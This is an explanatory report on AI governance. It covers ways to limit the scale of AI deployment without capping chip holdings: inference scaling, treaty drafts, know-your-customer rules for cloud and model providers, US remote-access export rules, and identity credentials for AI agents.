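# Limiting the scale of AI deployment without capping chip holdings

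## What does it mean to limit AI deployment, and why look beyond limiting chips?

Limits on AI deployment restrict how much people, companies and governments may run existing AI systems. Most AI regulation so far concerns the earlier stage of making them. Both stages use the same kind of chips, often in the same buildings, but a rule on making a system can still leave people free to run it as much as they like.

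The most direct way to limit AI deployment is to cap the chips a state or company may hold. Governments and firms have strong reasons to refuse such a cap, so researchers and officials have looked for other ways to limit deployment, such as rules on who rents computing power, who is responsible for an AI agent, how many agents run at once, what a model is for, and how much electricity a data center draws.

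### Training and inference

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn one piece of text into another. To find good weights, the developer trains the model by running huge amounts of text through it, measuring how far its predictions of each next word are from the real one, and adjusting the weights slightly. This process repeats for weeks or months on thousands of specialized chips. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication.

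Inference means running a trained model, whose weights no longer change, to produce outputs. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word, and every token takes computation. Deployment scale is the total amount of inference, which can be measured in tokens, running agents or computing power.

Regulators have mostly based their thresholds on training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". An executive order from President Biden, since rescinded, required reporting above 10²⁶ FLOP, and California's AI safety law uses the same threshold. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the European, American and British regimes and found that none places any obligation on inference.

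After training ends, the same weights can still be made to do much more. A user can let the model run longer. "Reasoning" models write out their working before they answer, and more working often means better answers. *The Inference Gap*, by Caparelli Piochi, points out that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 even though it took only about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly a third of the European threshold. A company can also run more copies side by side, since copying weights costs next to nothing. And a developer can turn the model into an AI agent by putting it in a loop with tools such as a web browser, so that it carries out a long task with little human direction. One agent task can take hundreds of separate calls to the model, each with its own reasoning, and Caparelli Piochi notes that the inference can add up to far more computation than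 the training did. Training thresholds don't cover any of these uses, because the weights stay the same.

### Ord on the shift to inference

How much this matters depends on how far extra inference can stand in for extra training. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives a rough exchange rate: ten times more inference on a task improves performance about as much as three to ten times more pre-training, the first and largest phase of training. An earlier version of the analysis, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), has this as a rule of thumb, where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

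effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, well below every threshold above, is run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute. By the formula, those four orders of magnitude of inference are equivalent to 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute, so the model should perform about as well as one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the American threshold. A regulator who looked only at the training run would have allowed it.

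It is easy to read too much into the formula, because extra inference helps most where answers can be checked, as in mathematics and programming, and many techniques stop improving results beyond a certain amount of computation. Developers keep raising that limit, though. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning model. Someone who cares about only a few tasks could also greatly multiply the computation used for each. Ord does not conclude that thresholds are useless, because the most capable models will probably still come from large training runs, and those models also gain from extra inference.

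On this analysis, the effects depend on who the inference is for. If most of it goes to customers, longer thinking reduces the number of copies of a model that the same chips can run. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model can afterwards run "millions" of copies of it; if each copy needs a hundred times more inference, the chips support one percent as many. A count of copies is therefore a poor measure of deployment scale without knowing how much inference each copy uses. Customer inference also spreads easily over many sites, whereas a big training run benefits from being in one place. Ord expects this to weaken data-center monitoring, export controls and know-your-customer rules (duties on a provider to establish who its customers are), all of which are among the main alternatives to capping chips.

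The other possibility is that a lab spends the inference on itself, to build its next model. The simplest way is to let the current model work at length on hard problems, keep the best outputs and train on them. A more ambitious version runs in a loop:

1. Boost a model's performance with a lot of inference.
2. Train a new model to reach the boosted performance without the extra inference.
3. Boost the new model, and go round again.

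DeepMind built its Go program AlphaGo Zero this way. The program used a neural network to guide its search through possible moves. The developers trained the network to predict what the search would choose, and the improved network then guided a better search. After 40 days the program had an estimated Elo rating (the scale used to rank players) of 5,185, against 3,739 for the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Even without search, the final network played at professional strength. Ord was unsure whether this loop would work for language models, and in October 2025 he knew of no lab that had managed it.

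A lab's own use of its models is harder to limit than its customers' use because it leaves no customer records. The EU threshold would count this computation as training, but oversight starts only when the company puts the model on the European market, so a lab could make a lot of progress before outsiders knew. A limit that covers only customer use would miss what may be the most consequential inference.

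Including inference in a threshold also raises a problem of principle, described in the February 2025 version of the analysis. The threshold would have to identify dangerous uses of models, rather than dangerous models as training thresholds do, so a regulator would need to know what people do with a model after its release. Most alternatives to a chip cap eventually face this problem.

### What a chip holdings cap is

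All of these activities need chips, so one can try to limit the chips instead of the activities themselves. A chip holdings cap is a ceiling on the total AI computing power that a state or company may own or control. It is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision.

A training threshold limits the total number of operations used in training, measured in FLOP, while a cap on chip holdings limits how fast operations can be performed, measured in FLOP per second. (*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, notes that a treaty could use either.) The difference matters because a stock of chips can perform only so many operations in a day, whoever owns the model. Capping the stock therefore limits the combined computation for training, customer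 use and a lab's private use, without anyone having to distinguish between them.

The machinery that such a cap would need is easiest to see in a draft treaty from November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress toward AI that far exceeds human abilities. Under the draft:

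- States ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.
- Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, has to sit in a declared facility, and each state updates its register of clusters at least every 90 days.
- Inspectors verify what the chips in declared facilities are doing.
- The coalition's council *may* limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

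The figure is 16 partly because an undeclared cluster of that size would be of little use for breaking the ban. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed in 8-bit precision would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

The draft treaty has no cap on total chip holdings. The closest provision is an optional limit on producing new chips, meant to stop a state from accumulating so many that it could quit the treaty and race ahead. A state could hold a million declared chips and run permitted models on them day and night. Scher and colleagues accept this because they want AI development to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once one exists, they write, controls on inference "would require more invasive measures". *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on their proposal, adds that inspectors would then have to monitor even small clusters, and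 that containing the danger might be prohibitively difficult.

Some numerical limits on chips exist, but they apply to sales. A US rule of January 2026 restricts how many of Nvidia's H200 chips may go to China; CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated the maximum at about 850,000. In March, Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported talk of a further limit on each company's purchases. Neither limit covers chips that Chinese firms already own or make domestically, or any chips in the United States.

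### The case for a cap, and why states and firms resist it

The main advantage of a cap on chip holdings is that it would cover uses nobody has thought of yet, and that a lab could not avoid it by choosing not to serve customers.

Chips are also among the easiest things in AI to count. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Scher and colleagues think a data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They expect it to be quite difficult to find one with fewer than 100.

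The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads each. Scher and colleagues cite both arms control treaties in support of a limit on AI training, but they are closer precedents for a cap on chip holdings, since both limited what a state could own. They show that rivals can agree on numerical limits, but not that such limits would work for AI.

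Capping chip holdings would also have drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge several in their own plan, which leaves total holdings alone: lost benefits from AI, the loss of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and damage to industry and financial markets. A binding cap would presumably do more harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that even export controls, if too tight, would cut American technology firms off from major foreign markets and probably slow AI development. A holdings cap would also restrict these firms' sales at home.

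Sovereignty may be a bigger obstacle. Just to keep the chip count accurate, the draft requires each state to disclose where its clusters are, give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and admit foreign inspectors. A cap would also give other states a say in how large a domestic industry may grow. Technical work on verification offers little help here; *How to Catch a GPU* expressly excludes legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions from its analysis.

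A cap also restricts chips that read hospital scans as much as chips that plan cyberattacks. Scher and colleagues considered a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback, but preferred monitoring because they did not want to lose the benefits of harmless applications. A fixed number of chips also does not mean a fixed amount of AI. They use an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, so after two years the same chips could train about nine times as many models of that ability. The estimate covers only training, but if the computation needed for inference falls at a similar rate, a cap would allow more AI use each year unless the parties kept lowering it.

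The objection to capping chip holdings that seems hardest to answer is that countries would start from unequal positions. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the American advantage in total computing power at roughly ten to one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that, even on very aggressive assumptions, Huawei would produce about 5 percent of Nvidia's aggregate computing power in 2025 and 2 percent in 2027. If both countries froze their holdings, China would be agreeing to stay behind permanently, while a cap at China's present level would require the United States to give up about nine in ten of its chips. The tiered export scheme that the Biden administration drew up was similarly unequal. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes a middle group of countries that could earn better access but never the best, while China got none.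 A freeze would also favor companies that had bought chips early.

### Counting, capping and limiting use

People arguing about "chip controls" often conflate three measures: counting chips, capping their number, and limiting their use. Counting means keeping an inventory of how many chips there are and where. Capping means setting a maximum number. Limiting use means restricting what chips may do, however many there are. The draft treaty counts chips and limits their use, with a cap on production held in reserve. The American export rule caps sales without counting the chips China holds.

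Capping chip holdings, counting chips, and limiting their use depend on each other more than their advocates sometimes admit. A cap on holdings can't be verified without a count. A limit on use can work without a complete count inside one country, where a cloud company can refuse a customer, but between rival countries it covers only the chips that each side has declared. Scher and colleagues argue that risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total.

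Most of the alternatives to a cap on chip holdings are limits on use. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing inference and found that the technology for fifteen of them is already in commercial use, but that none of the twenty is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. International proposals for chip registries and computation caps depend on hardware tools such as on-chip metering, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that these tools do not yet exist at the quality a treaty would need.

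### What Washington and Beijing had said by December 2026

The United States and China, whose support any such limit would need, discussed AI at summits in September and November 2026. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly the same wording from both sides, except that the White House now calls AI "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. On November 19, shortly after Washington tightened its restrictions on chip exports, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi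 agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that both leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. However, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that neither government had explained how this would work. None of these reported commitments sets a numerical limit on chips, training or use.

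### Four questions for every alternative

Any proposed substitute for a chip cap has to answer the same four questions, and the cap's own answers give a baseline.

- What quantity does it bound? A chip cap bounds operations per second. Other limits bound customers, agents, purposes or megawatts, and each of these can stay flat while inference grows.
- Who must cooperate? A chip cap needs the state, the chip makers and the owners of data centers. Some alternatives also need every cloud company, or every developer who builds an agent.
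- What evades it? Hidden chips, chips rented abroad and better algorithms all get round a chip cap. A limit that works through providers has a different hole, since anyone with suitable hardware can run a downloadable model with no provider involved.
- What could a rival state observe? Very large data centers give themselves away by their size and power draw, while a hundred chips in an ordinary building probably do not.

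## What can cloud and model providers learn about their customers, and can that bound use?

Anyone who wants to run AI on a large scale without owning chips has to use a provider. Compute providers, such as Amazon Web Services and CoreWeave, rent out chips, and the customer brings the model and the software. Model providers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, run the model themselves and sell access to it. Some companies, including Google, do both.

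A compute provider knows how many chips a customer has rented and for how long, but usually can't tell exactly what the customer uses them for. A model provider counts every token and can read the text, but may know little about the customer beyond an email address and a card number. Most proposals to govern AI through providers focus on compute providers and borrow ideas from banking.

### Know-your-customer checks on rented chips

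American banks have to check who their customers are, find out who really owns a company that opens an account, and report suspicious activity to the government. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed similar duties for companies that rent out AI chips. At the time, US cloud companies had no obligation to verify a customer's identity before giving access to the most advanced chips. The scheme would work roughly like this:

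1. The provider identifies the customer, from proof of incorporation, a registered address, a list of directors and a tax number.
2. It finds the real owners, meaning anyone who has substantial control of the company or owns at least 25 percent of it. It collects their nationality, home address and government ID number, and checks these against official registers.
3. It asks what the computing power is for and, if the customer sublets any of it, who the subtenants are.
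4. It tracks the customer's use against a threshold.
5. It reports customers who fit a high-risk profile, such as a place on a sanctions list, close ties to a country of concern, money of unclear origin, or a request for far more computing power than today's leading models need.
6. It refuses or cuts off customers when the rules require it, and keeps a record of whom it served and whom it turned away.

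Step 4 measures use in chip-hours, which providers already record for billing. One chip-hour is one chip rented for one hour, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations at an H100's peak speed. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, a customer would reach it after about 28 million H100-hours. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, here about 14 million and 22 million hours. A customer who reaches the threshold without passing the checks loses access. The provider can do all of this without looking at the customer's code or data.

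*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) used interviews and the privacy policies of large and small companies to examine what else compute providers record.

| Data | What the provider learns | Could a customer fake it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, card details, IP address | Who the customer is | Yes, much of it |
| Hardware ordered and hours used | How much computation the customer could have done | Hardly or not at all |
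| Power draw and network traffic | Whether the work looks like training or inference | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| Code, data and model | Exactly what the customer is running | Providers don't normally collect this |

Providers can therefore measure well how much computation customers use, but a determined customer can mislead them about who is buying it. Heim and colleagues suggest vetting customers who may be hiding something the way banks vet high-risk clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners. They think such checks are workable because very few customers rent enough chips to build a frontier model.

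### What a company that sells model access can see

Heim and colleagues leave out companies that sell only access to a ready-made model, although they note that the same duties could help there. These companies measure use in more detail because they charge by the token, so they have a token count for every account by model and by day.

The amount of computation per token depends on the model. A language model performs roughly two operations per token for each parameter it uses, so a billion tokens from a model that uses 100 billion parameters take about ten times as much computation as a billion tokens from one that uses 10 billion. A token quota would therefore have to weight tokens by the model that processes them in order to limit computation consistently.

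The provider also sees where requests come from, unless the customer routes them through another country, and it sees their content, because prompts normally reach its servers in readable form. Companies keep copies for a while to check for abuse. In 2025 OpenAI kept developers' prompts and outputs for up to 30 days by default, and let approved customers opt for no retention. Anthropic could keep material that its filters had flagged for up to two years. Billing records last longer because accounting rules require them. An investigator who arrives six months later could therefore find out how much most customers had used, but not what they had used it for.

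### Providers as go-betweens for regulators

The case for working through providers is easiest to make for training. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips in one place, few companies own that many, and most other developers rent from them. The owners already keep records and can switch the machines off. Governments use private companies this way in other industries too. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, and banks report suspicious payments. Egan and Heim add that renting chips out gives a government more control than exporting them, because an exported chip cannot be taken back, while a provider can end a customer's access to a rented one at any time.

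Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers report, and enforce the rules. Providers can easily cut off a customer, since they close accounts all the time. But they can't currently block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data, because they don't otherwise know which model is running.

Egan and Heim explicitly exclude inference. Heim and colleagues cover large deployments and think providers could probably recognize one, but they also focus mainly on the small group of companies at the frontier. Ansari finds that the argument applies to inference in principle, since the same companies serve both training and inference, but that nobody has worked out how the checks would work on large numbers of small requests, many of them written by programs.

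The number of customers is one difficulty. Egan and Heim wanted a threshold at about the level of GPT-4, which cost $50 million to train by the estimate they cite. They expected only a handful of models to cross it, and a wide gap between the customers above it and those below. Inference customers presumably come in every size, from hobbyists to banks that send millions of requests a day, so many would fall just under any threshold a regulator set. Banking gives an idea of what it costs to check customers of every size. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022.

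A threshold for inference also has to be a rate, such as tokens per month or chips in use at once. A cumulative total makes sense for training because a training run ends. Inference continues for as long as people use the model, so its total keeps growing even when usage is steady. A company that ran 1,000 H100s around the clock would use 8.8 million chip-hours a year and pass the 28-million-hour mark in a little over three years.

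The most serious difficulty is that inference is easy to split across providers. The chips in a big training run exchange data constantly, but requests to a finished model mostly don't depend on each other, so a customer can send half of them to one provider and half to another and lose almost nothing.

### What the United States has required so far

American policy originally didn't treat renting out a computer as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, took this view in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced American chip could therefore rent one in a third country.

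The first attempt to change this was about identity. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make cloud companies verify their foreign customers, mainly because hackers were renting American servers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added reports on large training runs. A single proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would have carried out both orders:

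- US cloud companies would verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records on them.
- They would make their foreign resellers do the same.
- They would tell the Commerce Department when they knew of a deal that could let a foreign customer train a large model with the potential to help in cyberattacks.
- The department could restrict or ban accounts for particular foreign persons, or for customers in particular countries, after finding a pattern of malicious use.

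The AI part covered only training, so a foreign company could have run an existing model on any number of rented chips without triggering a report. In an earlier consultation, cloud companies and others had told the department that providers collected no standard set of information from new customers beyond an email address and payment method. Some predicted that skilled hackers would get around any identity check.

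The rule was still a proposal when Biden left office in January 2025, and no final version appears to have followed. Trump then revoked the 2023 order that was the basis for the training reports. The identity checks are based on an order he issued in 2021.

Congress has tried to give the department clearer powers. On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. According to Scott Wise, a trade lawyer at Crowell, the bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled chips as it regulates shipments, with licenses and penalties. A Senate version has sponsors from both parties, but there was no sign by early December 2026 that the Senate had passed it. A weaker bill, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*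 (2026). One of its sponsors said that companies needed "legal clarity" to do so.

Meanwhile the department attached conditions to the chips themselves. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way for H200 sales to China. It requires the buyer to have know-your-customer procedures that keep military and other barred users from reaching the chips remotely. The exporter has to give the bureau a list of any planned remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A buyer that rents out the chips also must not give barred users remote access to any algorithm trained on them, so the condition covers models as well as chips. None of these remote-access conditions limits how much an approved user may use the chips.

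*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, comes closer to a limit. An exporter needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center that it knows will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Chip sellers and data centers have to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. Data centers that already serve such companies above the limit have 90 days to get a license. The Bureau mentions running advanced models as well as training them, so inference counts. Recommendation systems for online shops and social networks are exempt.

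Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Like a chip cap, it limits operations per second, but it applies to rented chips. It is also a soft limit, because officials decide case by case whether to license more.

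The rule applies the threshold to a single data center, or to several that work together as a unified whole. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated data centers in different countries. Each data center stays below the threshold, but the company has 7,000 chips in total. It would struggle to train a large model on chips so far apart, but it could run copies of a finished model on them without much trouble. Officials might decide that the company's own software links the ten sites into a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to comment on how the rule adds up computing power across sites.

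*Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Nvidia had told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. This limits China's share of a company's revenue but not the amount of computing the company can sell there. A cloud company with $1 billion in revenue could sell up to $490 million worth of computing to Chinese customers, and if it doubled its business elsewhere, it could double its Chinese business too.

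### Turning identification into a limit

A know-your-customer rule alone doesn't limit use, because a customer that passes the checks can buy as much as it can pay for. To limit each customer's use, a government would also have to set a quota, and someone would have to add up the customer's use across all providers.

Setting a quota is much easier than adding up a customer's use. Model providers already limit how many tokens an account may use per minute, for commercial reasons, and Heim and colleagues list cutting a customer's computing power among the penalties a compute provider could apply.

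If a rule allowed each customer 10 billion tokens a month, a company that wanted 40 billion could open accounts with four providers and buy 10 billion from each. Even if all four checked the company's documents, each would see a customer within its quota.

Now suppose the providers send their monthly totals to a central body, along with each customer's verified identity. The body finds the company's name four times, adds up its totals to get 40 billion tokens, and tells the providers to cut that to 10 billion. The company then sets up three subsidiaries, and each opens an account with a different provider. Unless the providers have traced the owners, the body sees four customers with 10 billion tokens each. Even if they have, a 25 percent ownership test can fail, because five investors with 20 percent each all fall below it, so someone has to find out who controls the subsidiaries.

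The company could instead buy the missing 30 billion from a reseller, which needs a far bigger quota because it has many clients. The central body sees one very large customer, and only the reseller knows who its clients are. The department's 2024 proposal raised this problem about foreign resellers of cloud services, which might not keep track of their customers' identities.

Banks have dealt with the same trick, called "structuring", for decades. US banks must report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so people began to split their money across accounts and days, which is now a crime. Egan and Heim expected AI customers to try something similar and wanted providers to share information to catch them. They warned that US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors, although the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have said that well-designed sharing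 about cyber threats is unlikely to be a problem. Heim and colleagues also want providers to report in a standard way, so that developers can't escape the rules by splitting their work among providers.

False accounts are even harder to link, because no real name connects them. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, to train their own models on the answers. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 of these accounts at once and mixed the traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

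That comes to fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average. Many ordinary users must have more than that, so a per-account quota would have stopped very little of it. The case also shows that a provider can catch a large operation by looking for patterns across accounts, but not how many other operations go unnoticed.

Providers also have little reason to investigate their customers closely, since they would lose revenue from any they turned away. Banks behaved much the same way at first. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did not enforce banks' reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston had to pay a $500,000 penalty.

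The central body would also need figures from abroad, or customers would move to providers in countries without quotas. Both papers note this risk for their own schemes. Egan and Heim suggest something like the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental organization that sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that don't meet them. A separate problem is that governments might not believe each other's figures.

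Even a central body with perfect records would miss some use, since a lab's private use involves no customer and people can run downloaded models without a provider. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover in-house computing too. A verified customer may also run thousands of AI agents through one account, and the provider can't necessarily tell them apart.

Quotas per customer also don't limit total use, because the number of customers can grow. If a million customers each use 10 billion tokens a month, the total is 10 quadrillion, and if another million sign up and use as much, it doubles. Quotas would keep any single company from using a very large amount, which may be what a government wants if it fears one dangerous user. A government that wants to limit the total scale of deployment would do better to cap how much each provider may sell. This would require data from the providers'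 meters, but not the identities of their customers.

### The privacy objection

People ask chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and companies paste in contracts and source code. Monitoring this traffic to limit it could become mass surveillance. Ansari notes that privacy problems are worse for inference than for training, because monitoring each request directly affects the person who made it. The identity checks are also intrusive, since many providers would hold company owners' home addresses and ID numbers.

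Providers also have commercial reasons to resist. Cloud companies sell confidentiality, and some offer "confidential computing", in which the hardware prevents even the provider from seeing the customer's data. Egan and Heim expected an industry backlash against any rule that seriously affected privacy, and cited the FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple.

They answer that a provider can measure volume without reading any customer content, because chip-hours and tokens are already on the bill. An electricity company likewise knows how many kilowatt-hours a house uses without knowing what is on television there. For comparing customers across providers, Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies identify the customers they share without showing each other the rest of their lists. To enforce a quota, the companies would need a further step that adds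 up each shared customer's use.

A quota per customer works well for honest customers but less well for the people it is most meant to stop, who can split their use across accounts. A provider can discover that thousands of accounts belong to one company only by comparing IP addresses, payment details and the timing of requests, and often the requests themselves. The more strictly a government enforces the quota, the more providers have to find out about all their customers. A rule about what people use AI for would be even more intrusive, because providers can't tell a student's essay from a phishing campaign by counting tokens.

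Usage volume is also sensitive information. A central register of how much AI each customer uses would be valuable to competitors, since a sudden rise in a company's use might reveal a new product. It would also be useful to a government that wanted to put pressure on a newspaper or an opposition party. A cap on each provider's total sales avoids most of these problems, because the regulator needs only one figure from each provider. But the provider would then decide which customers go without when it reaches its cap, and it would probably serve whoever paid most.

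## Can AI agents be made to carry identities?

A provider that has verified a customer may still not know whether that customer runs one AI agent or a thousand. Websites have even less information. If someone gives an agent their password, the bank or airline sees what looks like an ordinary login by the account's owner. An agent ID would give the agent its own credential, which any website could check and which would be traceable to a responsible person or company.

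Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, explains the gap in *Built for Delegation* (2026) by comparing an agent with an accountant. An Estonian accountant who files a company's taxes logs in as herself. The tax office can see that she isn't the owner, what the company lets her do, and when her authority ends. If an agent does the same work, the tax office sees only the owner. In *Asserting the rule of law in tomorrow's agentic world*, a talk at a workshop of the UN's telecommunications agency, Précsényi (2026) described what is missing as a "digital power of attorney".

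### What an ID could identify

"Boeing 747" is the name of a type of aircraft, while the registration number on the tail belongs to one particular plane. Chan, Kolt, Wills and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, use this comparison to explain why the name of a model isn't enough. An ID could identify at least four different things:

| The ID identifies | Example | What a website learns | Does it allow a count of agents? |
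|---|---|---|---|
| The model | One version of Claude | Roughly what the agent can do | No, because any number of agents can use one model |
| The operator | The company that sells the agent | Whom to call if it malfunctions | No, because one company may run millions |
| The responsible person | The customer who set the task | Who has to answer for harm | No, because one person can run many |
| The running instance | The copy now booking that customer's flight | Which agent took which action | Yes, if every instance has exactly one ID |

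Chan and colleagues want each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session with Claude 3, to have an ID. They wanted investigators to know whom to investigate after an accident, and users to be able to check a system's safety certificates. They weren't trying to limit the number of agents. They think IDs are most worthwhile where an AI system could have a large effect, for example by moving money or contacting people.

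Any numerical limit on agents would need a rule for what counts as one instance, which isn't obvious. If an agent splits a research task among ten helpers, each a separate copy of the model, and combines their answers, an ID issuer could count this as one agent or as eleven. A developer could also reduce the number of IDs needed by having a single program do the ten jobs in turn.

### How a credential would work

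Most designs rely on digital signatures. A program generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can show to anyone. It uses the private key to sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Suppose Anna wants an agent to buy her a train ticket for no more than €100:

1. An issuer, which could be a government, a bank or an AI company, checks who Anna is. The agent's software generates a pair of keys, and the issuer signs a certificate that links the public key to Anna and has an expiry date.
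2. Anna signs a mandate that lets the holder of this key buy one ticket today for up to €100.
3. The agent signs its request to the railway's website with the private key, and attaches the certificate and the mandate.
4. The website checks the signatures, the date and the price, and looks up whether anyone has revoked the certificate.
5. If something goes wrong, Anna or the issuer revokes the certificate, and websites that check for revocation refuse it from then on.

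Giving AI agents identities would require very little that is new. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked tokens, one each for the user, the agent and the delegation between them. These would be built on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". Governments also have experience of revoking credentials on a large scale. In November 2017 Estonia suspended the certificates on about 760,000 national ID cards after researchers found a flaw in the cards' chips.

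The signature proves that the sender can use Anna's private key, but not that only one agent can use it. Software can copy a key like any other file, so a thousand instances could sign with the same one. Anna could prevent copying by locking the key inside a tamper-resistant chip, but a thousand instances could still send their requests to that chip to sign. A passport has a photograph to prevent this kind of sharing, but copies of the same model have no similar feature to tell them apart. Hardware attestation, in which a chip certifies what software it is running, might one day tie a key to a single instance.

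Standards bodies are working on parts of the system. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents within organizations. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a group working on how automated programs can sign their requests to websites. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed requests this way since 2025, with a key that belongs to OpenAI. The signature identifies what the table calls the operator, so a website can confirm that a visit comes from OpenAI's agent but can't tell from the signature whether a thousand visits come from one instance or a thousand.

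### Senator Warner's registry of trusted agents

The most detailed US proposal of 2026 is the AI AGENT Act, sponsored by Democratic Senator Mark Warner of Virginia. Warner released a draft on June 29 and introduced the bill on July 21. It is before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) described a federal registry for "trusted AI agents", but the entries would be companies. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* described it as a registry for sellers of agent software. Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, the June draft, has these terms:

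- Anyone who uses an online platform with more than 50 million US customers has the right to let an agent act for them there.
- The agent's provider has to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before its agents use the platform's special interface. People who run an agent only for themselves count as providers too.
- The FTC may let providers register by vouching for themselves. The FTC or an approved certifier then has 180 days to evaluate the registration.
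- Platforms may refuse agents whose provider hasn't registered, and agents that repeatedly facilitate fraud.
- The FTC can strike off a provider that breaks its duties to users, such as protecting their data and keeping records of what the agent did.
- NIST has 180 days to find or write standards for delegation credentials that users can limit and revoke.

A company would need only one registration, whether it had one agent or ten million. The clause in the draft that comes closest to limiting scale lets platforms charge a fee or restrict use when agents send requests more often than a threshold the platform sets. But the restriction has to be in proportion to the platform's costs and risks, and the provider can ask the FTC to review it.

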